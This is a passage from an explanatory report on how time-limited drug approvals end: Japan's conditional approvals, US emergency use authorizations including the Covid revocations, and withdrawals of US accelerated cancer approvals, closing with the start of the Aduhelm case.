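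The industry group FIRM warned in February 2026 that the change could discourage research. That is plausible for small companies, which often depend on early sales to finance later trials. The ministry originally argued for the scheme on the grounds that a long wait can be fatal, but that argument is somewhat weaker if companies stop developing the products.

A lower price during provisional approval seems fair, because insurers are paying for a product that may not work. Two of the first three products to reach a decision did not get full approval. Raising the price after full approval would also give the maker a reason to finish its study early instead of applying in the last weeks of the provisional term.

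### Three decisions are too few for a failure rate

Japan had granted eight conditional and time-limited approvals by March 2026. PMDA's list of newer approvals, *2026年度承認品目一覧（再生医療等製品）*, shows no others from April to early June. Two of the eight have ended, one is on its way to full approval, and five are still running.

Two failures in three decisions is a rate of 67%, but three decisions are too few to give a useful estimate. Even if the three products were a random sample of all products that might ever use the scheme, a 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate would run from about 9% to 99%. The sample was not random, because the first products came from a young field and won approval before the ministry had published detailed guidance. Comparing the rate with the 14% of US accelerated approvals that have ended in withdrawal is not useful either, because the US figure covers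 hundreds of mostly conventional drugs.

In 2025 the ministry said it would actively consider the scheme for therapies that makers had tested only abroad, if the disease is too rare for a new Japanese trial. Some of these therapies will have been tested in larger trials than HeartSheet or Stemirac were.

No time-limited approval in Japan has yet ended simply because the maker let the expiry date pass without acting. Terumo and AnGes both applied in time, and their approvals ended only after PMDA had reviewed the new data. But without an expiry date, neither company would have had to submit those data or ask for a decision.

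## 2020–2026: emergency use authorizations during and after Covid-19

FDA revoked its emergency use authorization of hydroxychloroquine for Covid-19 after 11 weeks, whereas Makena stayed on the market for 12 years. But most Covid authorizations lasted far longer than hydroxychloroquine's. Six drugs were still under emergency authorization in September 2026, more than three years after the public health emergency ended, partly because Congress had removed an expiry date from the law in 2013.

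### How section 564 works

Emergency authorizations rest on section 564 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2003 for military emergencies and extended to civilian ones in 2004. FDA can use it for drugs, vaccines and devices, including diagnostic tests, and for new uses of products it has already approved. The U.S. Code's *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies* sets out the process:

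1. An official determines that there is an emergency, or a significant potential for one. The Secretary of Homeland Security does this for attacks at home, the Secretary of Defense for threats to US forces, and the Secretary of Health and Human Services for threats to public health. (A formal finding of a "material threat" can take the place of this step.)
2. The health secretary, whose department (HHS) includes FDA, declares that circumstances justify emergency authorizations for a type of product, such as tests.
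3. FDA decides whether a particular product qualifies. It must be reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective" against a serious or life-threatening disease, and its known and potential benefits must outweigh its known and potential risks. There must also be no adequate, approved and available alternative.
4. FDA sets conditions. For an unapproved product, these normally include telling patients that they can refuse it and reporting any harms.
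5. The authorization ends when the health secretary terminates the declaration, or earlier if FDA revokes it.

An emergency need not be an epidemic. In August 2026, for example, HHS issued a declaration covering drugs for severe pain in combat casualties.

The "may be effective" standard is much lower than the one for ordinary approval, which FDLI's *FDA Emergency Use Authorization* (2021), a short legal history, describes as strict. FDA considers controlled trials "if available". It can require a maker to collect data on how well the product works but is not legally required to, so an emergency authorization may have no counterpart to the confirmatory trial. After a year, HHS must explain to the maker in writing what obstacles remain to full approval and what each side should do about them, but the maker has no deadline for its part.

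### The expiry date that Congress removed

The U.S. Code's *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies* (2010) contains an earlier version of section 564, under which a declaration expired after one year unless the health secretary renewed it. A declaration about a disease outbreak also required a formal public health emergency, and those emergencies lapse every 90 days unless the secretary extends them.

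The first big test of emergency use authorizations was the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic. HHS declared a public health emergency on 26 April 2009, and the next day FDA authorized unapproved uses of the antiviral drugs Tamiflu and Relenza, according to FDA's *Disposition of Certain Antiviral Drugs* (2010). HHS renewed the emergency every quarter until flu activity had been low for several months, then let it lapse on 23 June 2010, as CIDRAP News' *As EUAs expire, HHS says pandemic emergency is over* (2010) reported. The authorizations for antivirals, tests and respirators ended the same day, FDA (2010) announced.

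The H1N1 authorizations ended when the emergency did, after about 14 months. Ending them was easy because the outbreak had faded and Tamiflu and Relenza kept their ordinary approvals. The one-year limit had less effect on the antibiotic doxycycline, which the government wanted to be able to distribute quickly after an anthrax attack. HHS first issued a declaration for doxycycline in October 2008 and had renewed the declaration four times by July 2012. Officials had no obvious time to stop renewing it, because the threat of an anthrax attack does not fade as an epidemic does.

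In March 2013 Congress removed the one-year limit on emergency use declarations and the procedure for renewing them. It also dropped the requirement for a formal public health emergency and allowed declarations based on a "significant potential" for one. A declaration now continues until the health secretary ends it or the product's approval status changes.

Several emergency use declarations have lasted for years. HHS issued one covering tests for enterovirus D68, a respiratory virus, in February 2015 and ended it eight years later. FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization*, an archive that includes revocations from August 2025, still lists the declarations for Ebola, MERS and Zika tests as in effect. The Zika declaration dates from February 2016. Keeping a test available for a virus that might return is reasonable, but officials no longer have to reconsider the decision every year.

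### Why the authorizations survived May 2023

HHS declared a public health emergency for Covid-19 in January 2020 and extended it every three months until 11 May 2023. That declaration let the department make grants, sign contracts and investigate the disease, but according to FDA's *FAQs*, it did not allow emergency use authorizations. Those depended on four separate declarations under section 564, covering tests, respirators, other devices, and drugs and vaccines.

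All four depended on a determination from February 2020. In March 2023, eight weeks before the public health emergency ended, the health secretary amended it to find that there was an emergency "or a significant potential" for one. The authorizations could then remain in force even if the emergency was over.

Under the pre-2013 law, the Covid-19 authorizations would probably have ended in May 2023, as the influenza authorizations did in 2010, but with much greater consequences. *EUA COVID-19 Tests to Remain on US Market After PHE Expires*, from the trade newsletter G2 Intelligence, reports that more than 300 Covid tests had reached the US market through emergency authorization. Almost every test on sale would have lost its legal basis. HHS might instead have prolonged the public health emergency just to keep tests available. Separating the two declarations avoided that, but it also left the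 authorizations with no end date.

### How 18 authorizations ended

FDA's lists show 24 emergency authorizations for Covid drugs, vaccines and other biological products. Eighteen have ended:

| Main reason given by FDA | Products | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely to work, and risks outweighed benefits | Hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine (one authorization) | 1 |
| Resistant variants: FDA acted | Bamlanivimab alone | 1 |
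| Resistant variants and expired stock: maker asked | Bamlanivimab with etesevimab, REGEN-COV, sotrovimab, Evusheld, bebtelovimab | 5 |
| Maker no longer wanted to supply the product | Janssen vaccine, two sedatives, one dialysis product | 4 |
| Full approval, or enough approved alternatives | Remdesivir, one dialysis solution | 2 |
| Approved vaccines for some groups, and widespread immunity | Pfizer-BioNTech, Moderna and Novavax vaccines | 3 |
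| No reason in the list | Convalescent plasma, Actemra | 2 |

On 28 March 2020, FDA authorized the malaria drugs hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine for Covid-19, but only for hospital patients who could not join a clinical trial. It revoked the authorization on 15 June, after concluding that the drugs were unlikely to work and that their benefits no longer outweighed their risks, which included serious heart problems.

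FDA authorized bamlanivimab, an antibody made by Eli Lilly, in November 2020 for patients at high risk of severe disease, and revoked the authorization five months later, on 16 April 2021. By then, variants that resisted the drug had spread across the country, and doctors could not tell which variant a patient had before treatment. The original evidence for the drug could have been entirely sound, because the virus had since changed.

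The other antibodies kept their authorizations for years after resistant variants appeared, but doctors could not always use them. Section 564 lets FDA revise an authorization as well as revoke it, and the agency excluded regions where resistant variants were common. By the time the makers of REGEN-COV and Evusheld asked for revocation, neither product was authorized anywhere in the country, and their stock had expired. The formal end dates, both in December 2024, therefore overstate how long patients could get these drugs.

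Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary Janssen asked FDA in May 2023 to revoke the authorization for its Covid-19 vaccine. Janssen said that the last doses bought by the US government had expired, that there was no demand for more, and that it did not plan to update the vaccine for new variants. FDA revoked the authorization ten days later, 27 months after granting it. Janssen's stated reasons were commercial, but the vaccine's link to rare blood clots had probably reduced demand.

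The antiviral drug remdesivir is the clearest case of an emergency authorization being replaced by full approval. FDA revoked the authorization in April 2022, by which time full approval covered adults and most children. Test makers often asked for revocation themselves. In one batch, FDA revoked the authorizations of Curative's test and 15 other products, including face masks, according to Citeline's *FDA Revokes EUA For Curative Test, Slew Of Other COVID-19 Products*.

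### Why FDA could act in weeks

The 18 authorizations lasted 3.1 years on average, close to the 3.2-year average for US cancer indications withdrawn in 2014–2024, so emergency authorizations are not always short. But the FDA was unusually fast in the two cases where it acted on new evidence that a treatment would fail.

A maker has no right to a hearing under section 564, although FDA must publish its reasons. The law also commits these decisions to the agency's discretion, and US courts generally do not review them. A maker therefore has little prospect of delaying a revocation in court, as Ocaliva's maker did in Europe. Covis and AMAG kept Makena on sale for 30 months by using procedural rights they would not have had under an emergency authorization.

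Evidence also arrived quickly, because most Covid patients recover or die within weeks and hospitals had many of them in 2020. Researchers could therefore get a clear answer sooner than in a study of cancer survival or premature birth. Clear answers mattered because the low standard for authorization should in principle make revocation harder, since a drug with mixed results still "may be effective". For bamlanivimab, FDA did not need a new trial, because it could track the spread of resistant variants.

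Patients had substitutes too. When FDA revoked the authorization for bamlanivimab alone, patients could still get it with etesevimab, or get REGEN-COV. FDA had authorized remdesivir for some Covid patients six weeks before it revoked hydroxychloroquine's authorization. The agency therefore didn't have to answer the hardest argument in the Makena case, that withdrawal would leave patients with no treatment.

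Finally, the makers had less revenue to lose. Hydroxychloroquine is a cheap generic drug with other uses. When the government has bought doses in advance, as it did with Janssen's vaccine, revocation doesn't cut off steady prescription income. Genentech, by contrast, stood to lose hundreds of millions of dollars when FDA withdrew Avastin's breast cancer indication.

Congress could eliminate the right to a hearing for accelerated approvals, as with emergency use authorizations, but it could not copy the other advantages of emergency authorizations. FDA would still have to wait years for many confirmatory trials.

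### The vaccine revocations of August 2025

On 27 August 2025, FDA revoked the emergency use authorizations of the Pfizer-BioNTech, Moderna and Novavax vaccines. In a statement reported by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said FDA had approved vaccines for people at higher risk: Moderna's from the age of six months, Pfizer's from five years and Novavax's from 12.

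FDA's *Revocation of Emergency Use of Three Biological Products* (2025) gives the official reasons for the revocations. Approved vaccines were available for everyone aged 65 and over, and for younger people with a condition that put them at high risk. Immunity from infection and vaccination had also reduced severe illness and deaths. FDA said its decision was not based on safety concerns.

The agency revoked the authorizations on the broadest ground in section 564, that "other circumstances" made revocation appropriate to protect public health or safety, rather than on the ground that the vaccines failed to meet the criteria for authorization. It may have chosen this ground because the new approvals left out healthy people under 65, whom the authorizations had covered.

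There is a good case for the decision. Section 564 exists for emergencies, and by 2025 Pfizer and Moderna had had more than four years to seek full approval for their vaccines, and Novavax had had three. A company that wants to sell a vaccine to healthy people can run the trials and apply, as it would for any other vaccine. Kennedy said the vaccines remained available to all patients who chose them after consulting their doctors, which is possible because US doctors can prescribe approved products off-label.

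But off-label prescribing puts more of the decision on individual doctors than authorization does, and some pharmacies and insurers may be reluctant to support it. Removing the authorized option for healthy people also seems unlikely to protect public health if the vaccines had not become less safe. The FDA could have revised the authorizations to cover only people without an approved vaccine, much as it narrowed those of some Covid drugs.

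Kennedy's position adds to the worry that the decision was political. NewsNation reported that he had petitioned FDA in 2021 to rescind the vaccine authorizations, and four years later he headed the department that oversees the agency. When he announced the revocations, he complained that the Biden administration had used the authorizations to justify broad vaccine mandates. FDA's notice does not list mandates among its reasons, and they have no obvious bearing on whether a vaccine works.

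None of this proves that FDA's stated reasons were a pretext, since an official can want a result for political reasons and still have adequate medical grounds for it. But section 564 offers few ways to test those reasons. In the Makena case, FDA staff had to defend their proposal against the maker's experts, in public and before outside advisers. The vaccine makers had no right to anything similar. The discretion that let FDA revoke hydroxychloroquine's authorization after 11 weeks could also let a future administration revoke a useful product's authorization or leave an ineffective product authorized.

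### The authorizations that remain

Six Covid drugs still had emergency authorizations in September 2026, according to FDA's *Emergency Use Authorizations for Drugs and Non-Vaccine Biological Products*:

| Drug | First authorized | Who can receive it under the authorization |
|---|---|---|
| Baricitinib | November 2020 | Children aged 2 to 17 in hospital who need oxygen or breathing support |
| Paxlovid | December 2021 | High-risk adolescents aged 12 and over |
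| Lagevrio | December 2021 | High-risk adults who cannot get or safely use the alternatives |
| Kineret | November 2022 | Adults in hospital with pneumonia who are at risk of respiratory failure |
| Gohibic | April 2023 | Adults in hospital who have just started mechanical breathing support |
| Pemgarda | March 2024 | People aged 12 and over with weakened immune systems, to prevent infection |

Ending every authorization when the public health emergency expired in May 2023 could have harmed patients. Baricitinib and Paxlovid eventually received full approval for adults with Covid-19, but younger patients still depended on the emergency authorizations. People with weakened immune systems also still needed protection, because vaccines are unlikely to work well for them, and FDA first authorized Pemgarda for this group ten months after the emergency ended.

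Makers also need time to complete an ordinary application. Between 2017 and 2020, FDA ended the authorizations of six Zika tests. Four had obtained ordinary marketing permission, 22 to 33 months after they were first authorized, and the makers of the other two had asked to withdraw. Section 564 requires that no adequate approved alternative be available, but FDA did not end the authorizations of competing tests as soon as the first test gained ordinary permission. Applying that condition strictly could have left laboratories dependent on a single supplier.

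These arguments weaken with time. Lagevrio has been available for nearly five years without full approval, on a finding that it may be effective. Some delay may be unavoidable, but a company has less reason to hurry when its drug's authorization has no expiry date.

On 29 June 2026, Kennedy determined that circumstances no longer justified the Covid authorizations. HHS argued that approved products were widely available, people relied less on those under emergency authorization, and manufacturers had had years to prepare, according to MyChesCo's *HHS Sets Timetable to End COVID Emergency Authorizations*. Kennedy said the decision would reinforce public confidence that emergency powers are "temporary and targeted".

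The four declarations were still in force in early December 2026. The three for tests, respirators and other devices are now set to end on 26 December 2026, and the one for drugs and biological products on 29 June 2027.

FDA has softened the December deadline for devices. If by then a maker has applied for ordinary marketing permission and FDA has accepted the application for review, the agency does not intend to object to continued distribution while it decides, according to its *FAQs on Emergency Use Authorizations (EUAs) for Medical Devices Related to COVID-19*. A pending application similarly keeps a product on sale in Europe and Japan. FDA's policy avoids a sudden shortage of tests, but a weak test could also stay on the market until FDA decides.

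After the June 2027 date, doctors will still be able to prescribe Paxlovid, baricitinib and Kineret off-label, because FDA has approved all three for other patients or diseases. If FDA has not approved Lagevrio, Gohibic or Pemgarda by then, doctors will be able to continue the drug only in patients who have already received it and still need it.

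## 2021–2024: the review of US cancer approvals and what the counts show

Seven cancer indications lost their accelerated approval in 2021, one more than from 1992 to 2019 combined. FDA's cancer centre had begun reviewing approvals whose confirmatory trials had failed and asking manufacturers to withdraw them. By August 2024, 19% of the cancer indications that FDA had granted accelerated approval up to 2022 had lost it. The share of drugs that failed to show a benefit to patients is higher, because FDA converted some accelerated approvals to regular ones on evidence similar to the evidence for the original approval.

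### Ten failed immunotherapy approvals

FDA's Oncology Center of Excellence began its review in late 2020, according to The Cancer Letter's *FDA cancels second ODAC in a row* (2021). It started with checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that block the proteins PD-1 or PD-L1 so that immune cells can attack a tumour. The ASCO Post's *FDA ODAC Meeting Focuses on 'Dangling' Accelerated Approvals* reports that 35 of the first 76 US approvals of these drugs, which covered many cancers, were accelerated. Ten of those 35 were "dangling", meaning that they remained in place after a failed trial.

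The early evidence for these ten had been weak. Nine rested on trials with no comparison group, and in seven, only 10% to 20% of patients had tumours that responded. The FDA had approved them anyway because the responses lasted a long time and patients had no other treatment.

Four companies each gave up an indication between December 2020 and March 2021:

- Bristol Myers Squibb withdrew nivolumab (Opdivo) for small cell lung cancer.
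- AstraZeneca withdrew durvalumab (Imfinzi) for previously treated bladder cancer.
- Merck withdrew pembrolizumab (Keytruda) for small cell lung cancer.
- Roche withdrew atezolizumab (Tecentriq) for previously treated bladder cancer.

Mezher (2021) explains in *Industry-wide accelerated approval review yields four withdrawals* that all four drugs had failed to lengthen survival. Some of the results were old. Results from Opdivo's two trials came out in 2018, the year FDA approved it for this cancer. Tecentriq failed its first trial in 2017, and FDA then let Roche substitute a second. That trial was still running when Roche withdrew the indication, citing the arrival of new treatments.

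None of these companies requested a hearing. Ten years earlier Genentech, part of Roche, had fought for 11 months to keep Avastin's breast cancer indication. The companies probably had less to lose in 2021, since all four drugs stayed on sale for other cancers and the lost uses were for patients who had already tried other treatments.

### The April 2021 meeting

FDA took the other six indications to its outside cancer advisers on 27–29 April 2021. The votes are from The ASCO Post, and the outcomes are from two FDA lists, *Withdrawn* and *Verified Clinical Benefit*.

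| Drug and cancer | Advisers' vote | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Tecentriq, triple-negative breast cancer | 7–2 to keep | Withdrawn October 2021 |
| Tecentriq, first treatment for bladder cancer | 10–1 to keep | Withdrawn December 2022 |
| Keytruda, first treatment for bladder cancer | 5–3 to keep | Converted August 2021 |
| Keytruda, liver cancer | 8–0 to keep | Converted January 2024 |
| Keytruda, stomach cancer | 6–2 to end | Withdrawn February 2022 |
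| Opdivo, liver cancer | 5–4 to end | Withdrawn July 2021 |

The advisers' votes were a poor predictor of whether an approval would last. Ten of the 11 advisers supported Tecentriq's bladder cancer indication, but it ended 19 months later. Keytruda won only a narrow majority for the same cancer and soon received full approval. Of the ten dangling approvals, eight eventually ended and FDA converted two to full approval.

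The hardest case was probably Tecentriq for triple-negative breast cancer, an aggressive type with few treatments. AJMC's *FDA Panel Votes to Keep 4 of 6 “Dangling Approvals”* (2021) recounts the argument. In the original trial, patients took Tecentriq with protein-bound paclitaxel, and the median time before the cancer grew or the patient died was 7.4 months, against 4.8 months on placebo. In a later trial with ordinary paclitaxel, Tecentriq did not delay the cancer, and patients on placebo survived longer.

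Genentech pointed out that the chemotherapy differed, much as it had with Avastin, and that patients in the later trial had received steroids beforehand. But the company's medical director for the drug conceded that no single factor clearly explained the difference in results. He also said the original trial would be difficult to repeat because the drug already had approval in 89 countries and few patients would risk getting chemotherapy alone. The advisers voted to keep the indication mainly because patients had so few other treatments.

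Some advisers argued for keeping a bladder cancer approval because the drug did little harm. Andrea Apolo of the National Cancer Institute said of Tecentriq that "there aren't enough harms, really, to pull it", which reverses the usual burden of proof. Apolo had a better argument in the data, since the trial had only narrowly missed its survival target at an interim analysis and final results were still to come. Waiting for a nearly finished trial is reasonable if someone acts on the result, and Roche did withdraw Tecentriq for bladder cancer.

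Companies soon began withdrawing indications before such meetings took place. In December 2021 FDA cancelled its second advisory meeting in a row after makers withdrew two indications, The Cancer Letter reported. Citeline's *Two Years In US Accelerated Approval Withdrawals* counted 20 voluntary withdrawals starting in December 2020, nearly all of them cancer indications included in the review. The prospect of FDA staff going over a failed trial in public seems to have led companies to drop many of the indications that formal withdrawal was meant to remove.

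### From six withdrawals to 31

Kaltenboeck and colleagues, writing in April 2026, count six withdrawn cancer indications between 1999 and 2021 and 25 since. According to FDA's dates, all six early withdrawals took effect between November 2011 and October 2013. The first of the remaining 25 was Lartruvo in February 2020, more than six years later.

Anyone can now check such counts, because FDA publishes its cancer approvals in three lists: withdrawn, converted and pending. The pending list, which FDA calls *Ongoing*, describes the trial each maker must complete and gives its original due date, so readers can see a delay even if the deadline has been extended. For European authorisations, researchers had to piece together these dates.

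A withdrawal rate can also change a lot without any change in the drugs. FDA's 2018 review covered the 93 cancer indications approved between December 1992 and May 2017, according to *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications*. Six withdrawals had taken effect by then, or about 6%. FDA now lists 16 withdrawals among indications approved in those years, or about 17%. Some of the increase came from trials that finished after 2017. But several of the drugs had already failed by 2017, so the 6% withdrawal rate was well below the failure rate.

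There was no comparable wave of withdrawals outside cancer in the years that study covers. Of 57 non-cancer indications approved between 1992 and 2018, one was withdrawn for lack of evidence that the drug worked, more than 11 years after approval.

### What happened to 167 indications

*Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Cliff and colleagues, 2025) has the most complete cohort. It covers all 167 cancer indications that received accelerated approval from 1992 to 2022, with follow-up until August 2024.

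| Status in August 2024 | Indications | Share of all 167 | Share of the 133 resolved | Median time from approval (middle half) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converted | 102 | 61% | 77% | 3.10 years (1.90–4.83) |
| Withdrawn | 31 | 19% | 23% | 3.83 years (2.83–7.58) |
| Pending | 34 | 20% | – | – |

The withdrawn share is 19% (31 of 167) with pending cases included and 23% (31 of 133) without them. Excluding them assumes that they will turn out like the resolved cases, but so far a smaller share of them has been withdrawn. By August 2026, FDA had converted about 15 more of these indications and added one, Trodelvy for bladder cancer, to its withdrawn list. This lowers the withdrawn share of resolved cases to about 21%. The share could rise again because the slowest cases are still open and FDA lists a withdrawal only after it publishes a formal notice or changes the label.

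Tibau and colleagues put the reasons for withdrawal into three groups:

- 12 indications (39%) ended because the drug showed no benefit.
- 10 (32%) ended over concerns about safety, efficacy or both.
- 9 (29%) ended because confirmatory data were missing.

In the last group, patients and doctors never got an answer. Some of those drugs may have worked.

Withdrawal took a median of 3.81 years if the confirmatory trial was under way at approval and 7.31 years if it was not. Withdrawal was also more common when no trial was under way. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), a companion study of the 102 conversions, found that 81 had a trial under way at approval. Of all 133 resolved indications, 100 had a trial under way and 33 did not. Subtracting the conversions leaves 19 withdrawals in the first group (19%) and 12 in the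 second (36%).

Starting a trial early surely saves time, but whether it prevents failure is less clear, because a company may be more willing to pay for a large trial in advance when its drug is promising. The link between early trials and fewer withdrawals also lost statistical significance once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons they made.

Among resolved approvals, the withdrawal rate roughly doubled between 1992–2012 and 2013–2022. By FDA's dates, eight of the 54 from the earlier period were withdrawn (15%), which leaves 23 of 79 (29%) for the later one. The rates given by Tibau and colleagues, 11% and 35%, overstate the change. The rate may have risen because FDA enforced the rules more firmly, accepted weaker evidence for approval, or both.

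### What a seven-year expiry date would have touched

Japan allows conditional approvals an initial term of up to seven years. The quartiles in the table give a rough idea of how many indications would have lost their US accelerated approval under the same limit because FDA had not converted them by then.

Three-quarters of the 102 conversions took 4.83 years or less, so at most 25 can have taken more than seven years. Among the 31 withdrawals, the slowest quarter took at least 7.58 years and the median was 3.83 years, so at least about eight and at most 15 were still approved at seven years.

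An exact count from FDA's lists shows that nine of the 31 withdrawals took more than seven years, as did 11 of the 105 conversions up to August 2024. Indications that FDA or the maker later withdrew were therefore almost three times more likely to reach the seven-year expiry date than converted ones (29% against 10%). But because conversions were much more common, the date would have passed before slightly more conversions than withdrawals.

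A seven-year limit would have removed about 23 years of approval in total from the nine withdrawn indications, or 14% of the roughly 161 years that all 31 indications spent on the market. Mylotarg and Celebrex, a painkiller that FDA had also approved for preventing bowel polyps, account for ten of the 23 years. Six of the nine indications date from before 2013. The limit would do less about recent failures, because most of them ended within seven years anyway.

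A strict time limit would have harmed patients taking drugs whose approval FDA later confirmed. FDA took more than 17 years to convert clofarabine (Clolar), for children whose leukaemia had returned after at least two treatments, to regular approval. A strict limit would have ended its approval in 2011.

With a shorter term, more approvals would have expired before they were withdrawn or converted. A five-year term would have ended before 12 of the withdrawals and 23 of the conversions. Those conversions would often have been of weaker drugs, since Tibau and colleagues found that drugs that lengthened survival were converted after a median of 2.15 years and the others after 3.70.

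These counts describe what makers did without a deadline, so they cannot show what would happen with one. A company whose approval could expire would have started its trial earlier or chosen an outcome it could measure faster. Some small companies might not have sought approval at all. The FDA would have acted differently too, perhaps by granting extensions or accepting weaker evidence as the date approached. With a deadline, perhaps 9 of the 11 slow conversions would have been quick, or perhaps none would have been.

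A fixed term would also conflict with trial due dates that FDA has accepted. Tovorafenib (Ojemda), for a childhood brain tumour, received accelerated approval in April 2024, and FDA gives April 2032 as the original due date for its trial. Under a seven-year limit, the approval would expire a year before the results were due.

### After the failed trial

An expiry date counted from approval does not shorten the time between a negative trial result and a withdrawal. Gyawali, Rome and Kesselheim (2021) studied that interval in *Regulatory and clinical consequences of negative confirmatory trials*. They found 18 cancer indications, for ten drugs, where the confirmatory trial had missed its main goal (16) or the maker had never completed it (2).

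By July 2021, makers had voluntarily withdrawn 11 of the 18, and FDA had revoked one, Avastin's use in breast cancer. Six remained, including four of the indications from the April meeting. Given what later happened to those four, 14 of the 18 ultimately ended and four were converted.

The median time from the announcement of a negative result to withdrawal was 1.6 years. Lartruvo took three months and Tecentriq's bladder cancer indication nearly four years. (The median leaves out Iressa, which FDA restricted long before AstraZeneca gave it up.)

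FDA had converted two of the 18 to regular approval despite the failed trials. Its decision on Opdivo for melanoma is defensible because it relied on other, successful trials of the drug. The Avastin conversion for glioblastoma, a brain cancer, is harder to defend because the drug delayed the tumour's growth but did not improve survival, the trial's main measure, or quality of life.

Treatment guidelines changed less than the labels did. Gyawali and colleagues looked up 14 of the indications in the National Comprehensive Cancer Network's guidelines. The network had dropped three and downgraded two, but it still gave eight one of its two highest ratings. Those eight included Avastin for breast cancer, almost ten years after FDA revoked that use.

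Parikh, Hubbard and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to US Cancer Drugs With Lack of Confirmed Benefit*, used health records to study five indications that makers later withdrew, in breast, bladder, liver, stomach and small cell lung cancer. Between approval and withdrawal, the drugs made up 1,361 of the treatments that eligible patients started, or 26.1%.

That figure shows that an unproven drug can become widely used in its field within a few years. It does not apply to cancer patients in general, because the researchers picked indications that had failed and had enough patients to analyse.

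Doctors used the drugs less after negative tr, but did not stop using them. Across the five cancers, the drugs' share of new treatments fell from 35.5% before the negative trial was published to 15.7% between publication and withdrawal. In stomach cancer it fell from 71% to 39%. The comparison is imprecise because companies often announce results well before a journal publishes them. In small cell lung cancer, the publication date that Parikh and colleagues used falls after the withdrawal. *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval* (Craven, 2025) reports on a later study that also found use falling after a negative trial.

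### The case for accepting some failures

FDA officials regard a modest number of withdrawals as a trade-off for early access. In April 2021 Julia Beaver and Richard Pazdur, who led the work of the agency's cancer centre, said that makers had withdrawn only ten of more than 155 accelerated cancer approvals. They called the programme highly successful, The ASCO Post reports. The number of withdrawals has tripled since then, but most accelerated cancer approvals are still converted to regular approval.

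Patients are also more likely to have received a drug under an approval that was later converted than under one that was withdrawn. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimated that 178,708 people on Medicare took cancer drugs under accelerated approvals granted from 2012 to 2020. About 80% of them took a drug for an indication that FDA later converted to regular approval, and 17% for one that was later withdrawn.

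Naci and colleagues estimate that early access added about 76,000 years of life and cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite a separate estimate of 263,000 years across 911,000 patients. A scheme that waited for survival data would have lost much of this large benefit.

The benefits were uneven, however. Three approvals, two for lung cancer and one for melanoma, produced 68% of the years gained in the Medicare study. Fewer than half the patients received a drug that lengthened survival. Medicare paid about $26,000 for each added year of life for melanoma and $4.5 million for breast cancer.

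Tibau and colleagues found some early signs of which drugs would fail. They graded the original trials on a European Society for Medical Oncology scale of how much a treatment helps patients. Across their two studies combined, 24 of 86 indications with low scores were withdrawn (28%), compared with 5 of 44 with higher scores (11%). Drugs aimed at a specific genetic change in the tumour were also less likely to fail.

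But FDA went on to convert 62 of the low-scoring indications to regular approval. Refusing every low-scoring indication would have prevented 24 failures and delayed those 62. That looks like a bad trade if conversion means that the drug works.

### Conversions that rest on surrogates again

*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) examined 46 cancer indications approved from 2013 to 2017, all with more than five years of follow-up. The FDA had converted 29 of them (63%) to regular approval, but only 20 (43%) had improved survival or quality of life in a confirmatory trial. Makers had withdrawn ten (22%), while almost twice as many, 19 (41%), had failed to show either benefit.

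The researchers also looked at what FDA had relied on in 48 conversions of indications approved from 2013 to 2023:

| Basis for conversion | Conversions |
|---|---|
| Longer survival | 19 |
| Longer time before the cancer grew or the patient died | 21 |
| Tumour response and how long it lasted | 5 |
| Tumour response alone | 2 |
| None: the confirmatory trial was negative | 1 |

Liu and colleagues report that 60% of conversions relied on surrogates, including the one conversion with a negative trial. The trade publication BioCentury attacked the paper in an article headlined *Drive-by analysis of accelerated approval is intellectual malpractice*.

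The 60% combines evidence of very different quality. A drug that first shrank tumours in a trial with no comparison group, and then delayed the cancer's progression in a randomised trial, has passed a harder test than its first. Tibau and colleagues found in the companion study that 75 of 98 confirmatory trials behind conversions showed at least an intermediate benefit on the European scale, though only 34 of 102 showed longer survival.

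The seven conversions based on tumour response are much weaker, because FDA was largely using a surrogate to confirm the same surrogate. Edward Cliff, one of the critics, also warns that FDA loses leverage when it converts an approval, making it harder to get further trials finished or to remove the drug. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) reports that he would stress survival in highly lethal cancers and good quality-of-life data in slower ones, where later treatments can obscure a difference in survival.

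What a trial measures directly affects the withdrawal rate. Survival was a main goal in all 16 completed trials that Gyawali and colleagues classed as failures. This is partly a result of their method, which deliberately excluded drugs that met a surrogate goal without lengthening survival. Even so, they see a perverse incentive, because a company that tests for survival runs a greater risk of losing its approval than one that measures tumours again.

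FDA still sets some makers the easier test. For zenocutuzumab (Bizengri), approved in December 2024 for pancreatic cancers with a rare gene fusion, FDA asks for response rates in at least 50 patients, with no comparison group. This cancer is so rare that a randomised trial might never enrol enough patients. FDA approved the drug because it shrank tumours, and will count it as a success if it shrinks them in enough further patients, whether or not anyone has lived longer.

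## 2021–2024: Aduhelm, the US reform law of 2022 and its first use

In December 2022 Congress gave FDA more control over confirmatory trials and a shorter procedure for withdrawing accelerated approvals. Congress considered an automatic expiry date but left it out, so an approval still continues until someone ends it. FDA first used the new procedure on the cancer drug Pepaxto. The procedure took less than eight months, but FDA didn't start it until 26 months after learning that the drug's trial had failed.

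### Aduhelm: a surrogate after two conflicting trials

The push for reform came largely from a dispute over aducanumab (Aduhelm), an antibody made by Biogen. It clears amyloid plaques, clumps of protein that build up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen stopped both of its large trials in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. It then analysed a fuller set of data and found that patients on the high dose had declined somewhat more slowly than those on placebo in one trial, but not in the other.

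In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether the favourable trial could reasonably serve as the main evidence that Aduhelm worked. Ten voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes.

FDA approved the drug anyway on 7 June 2021, but switched to accelerated approval. The official basis was that Aduhelm reduced plaque, which FDA considered reasonably likely to predict slower decline. The agency had not asked the advisers to vote on that argument, and three of them resigned.

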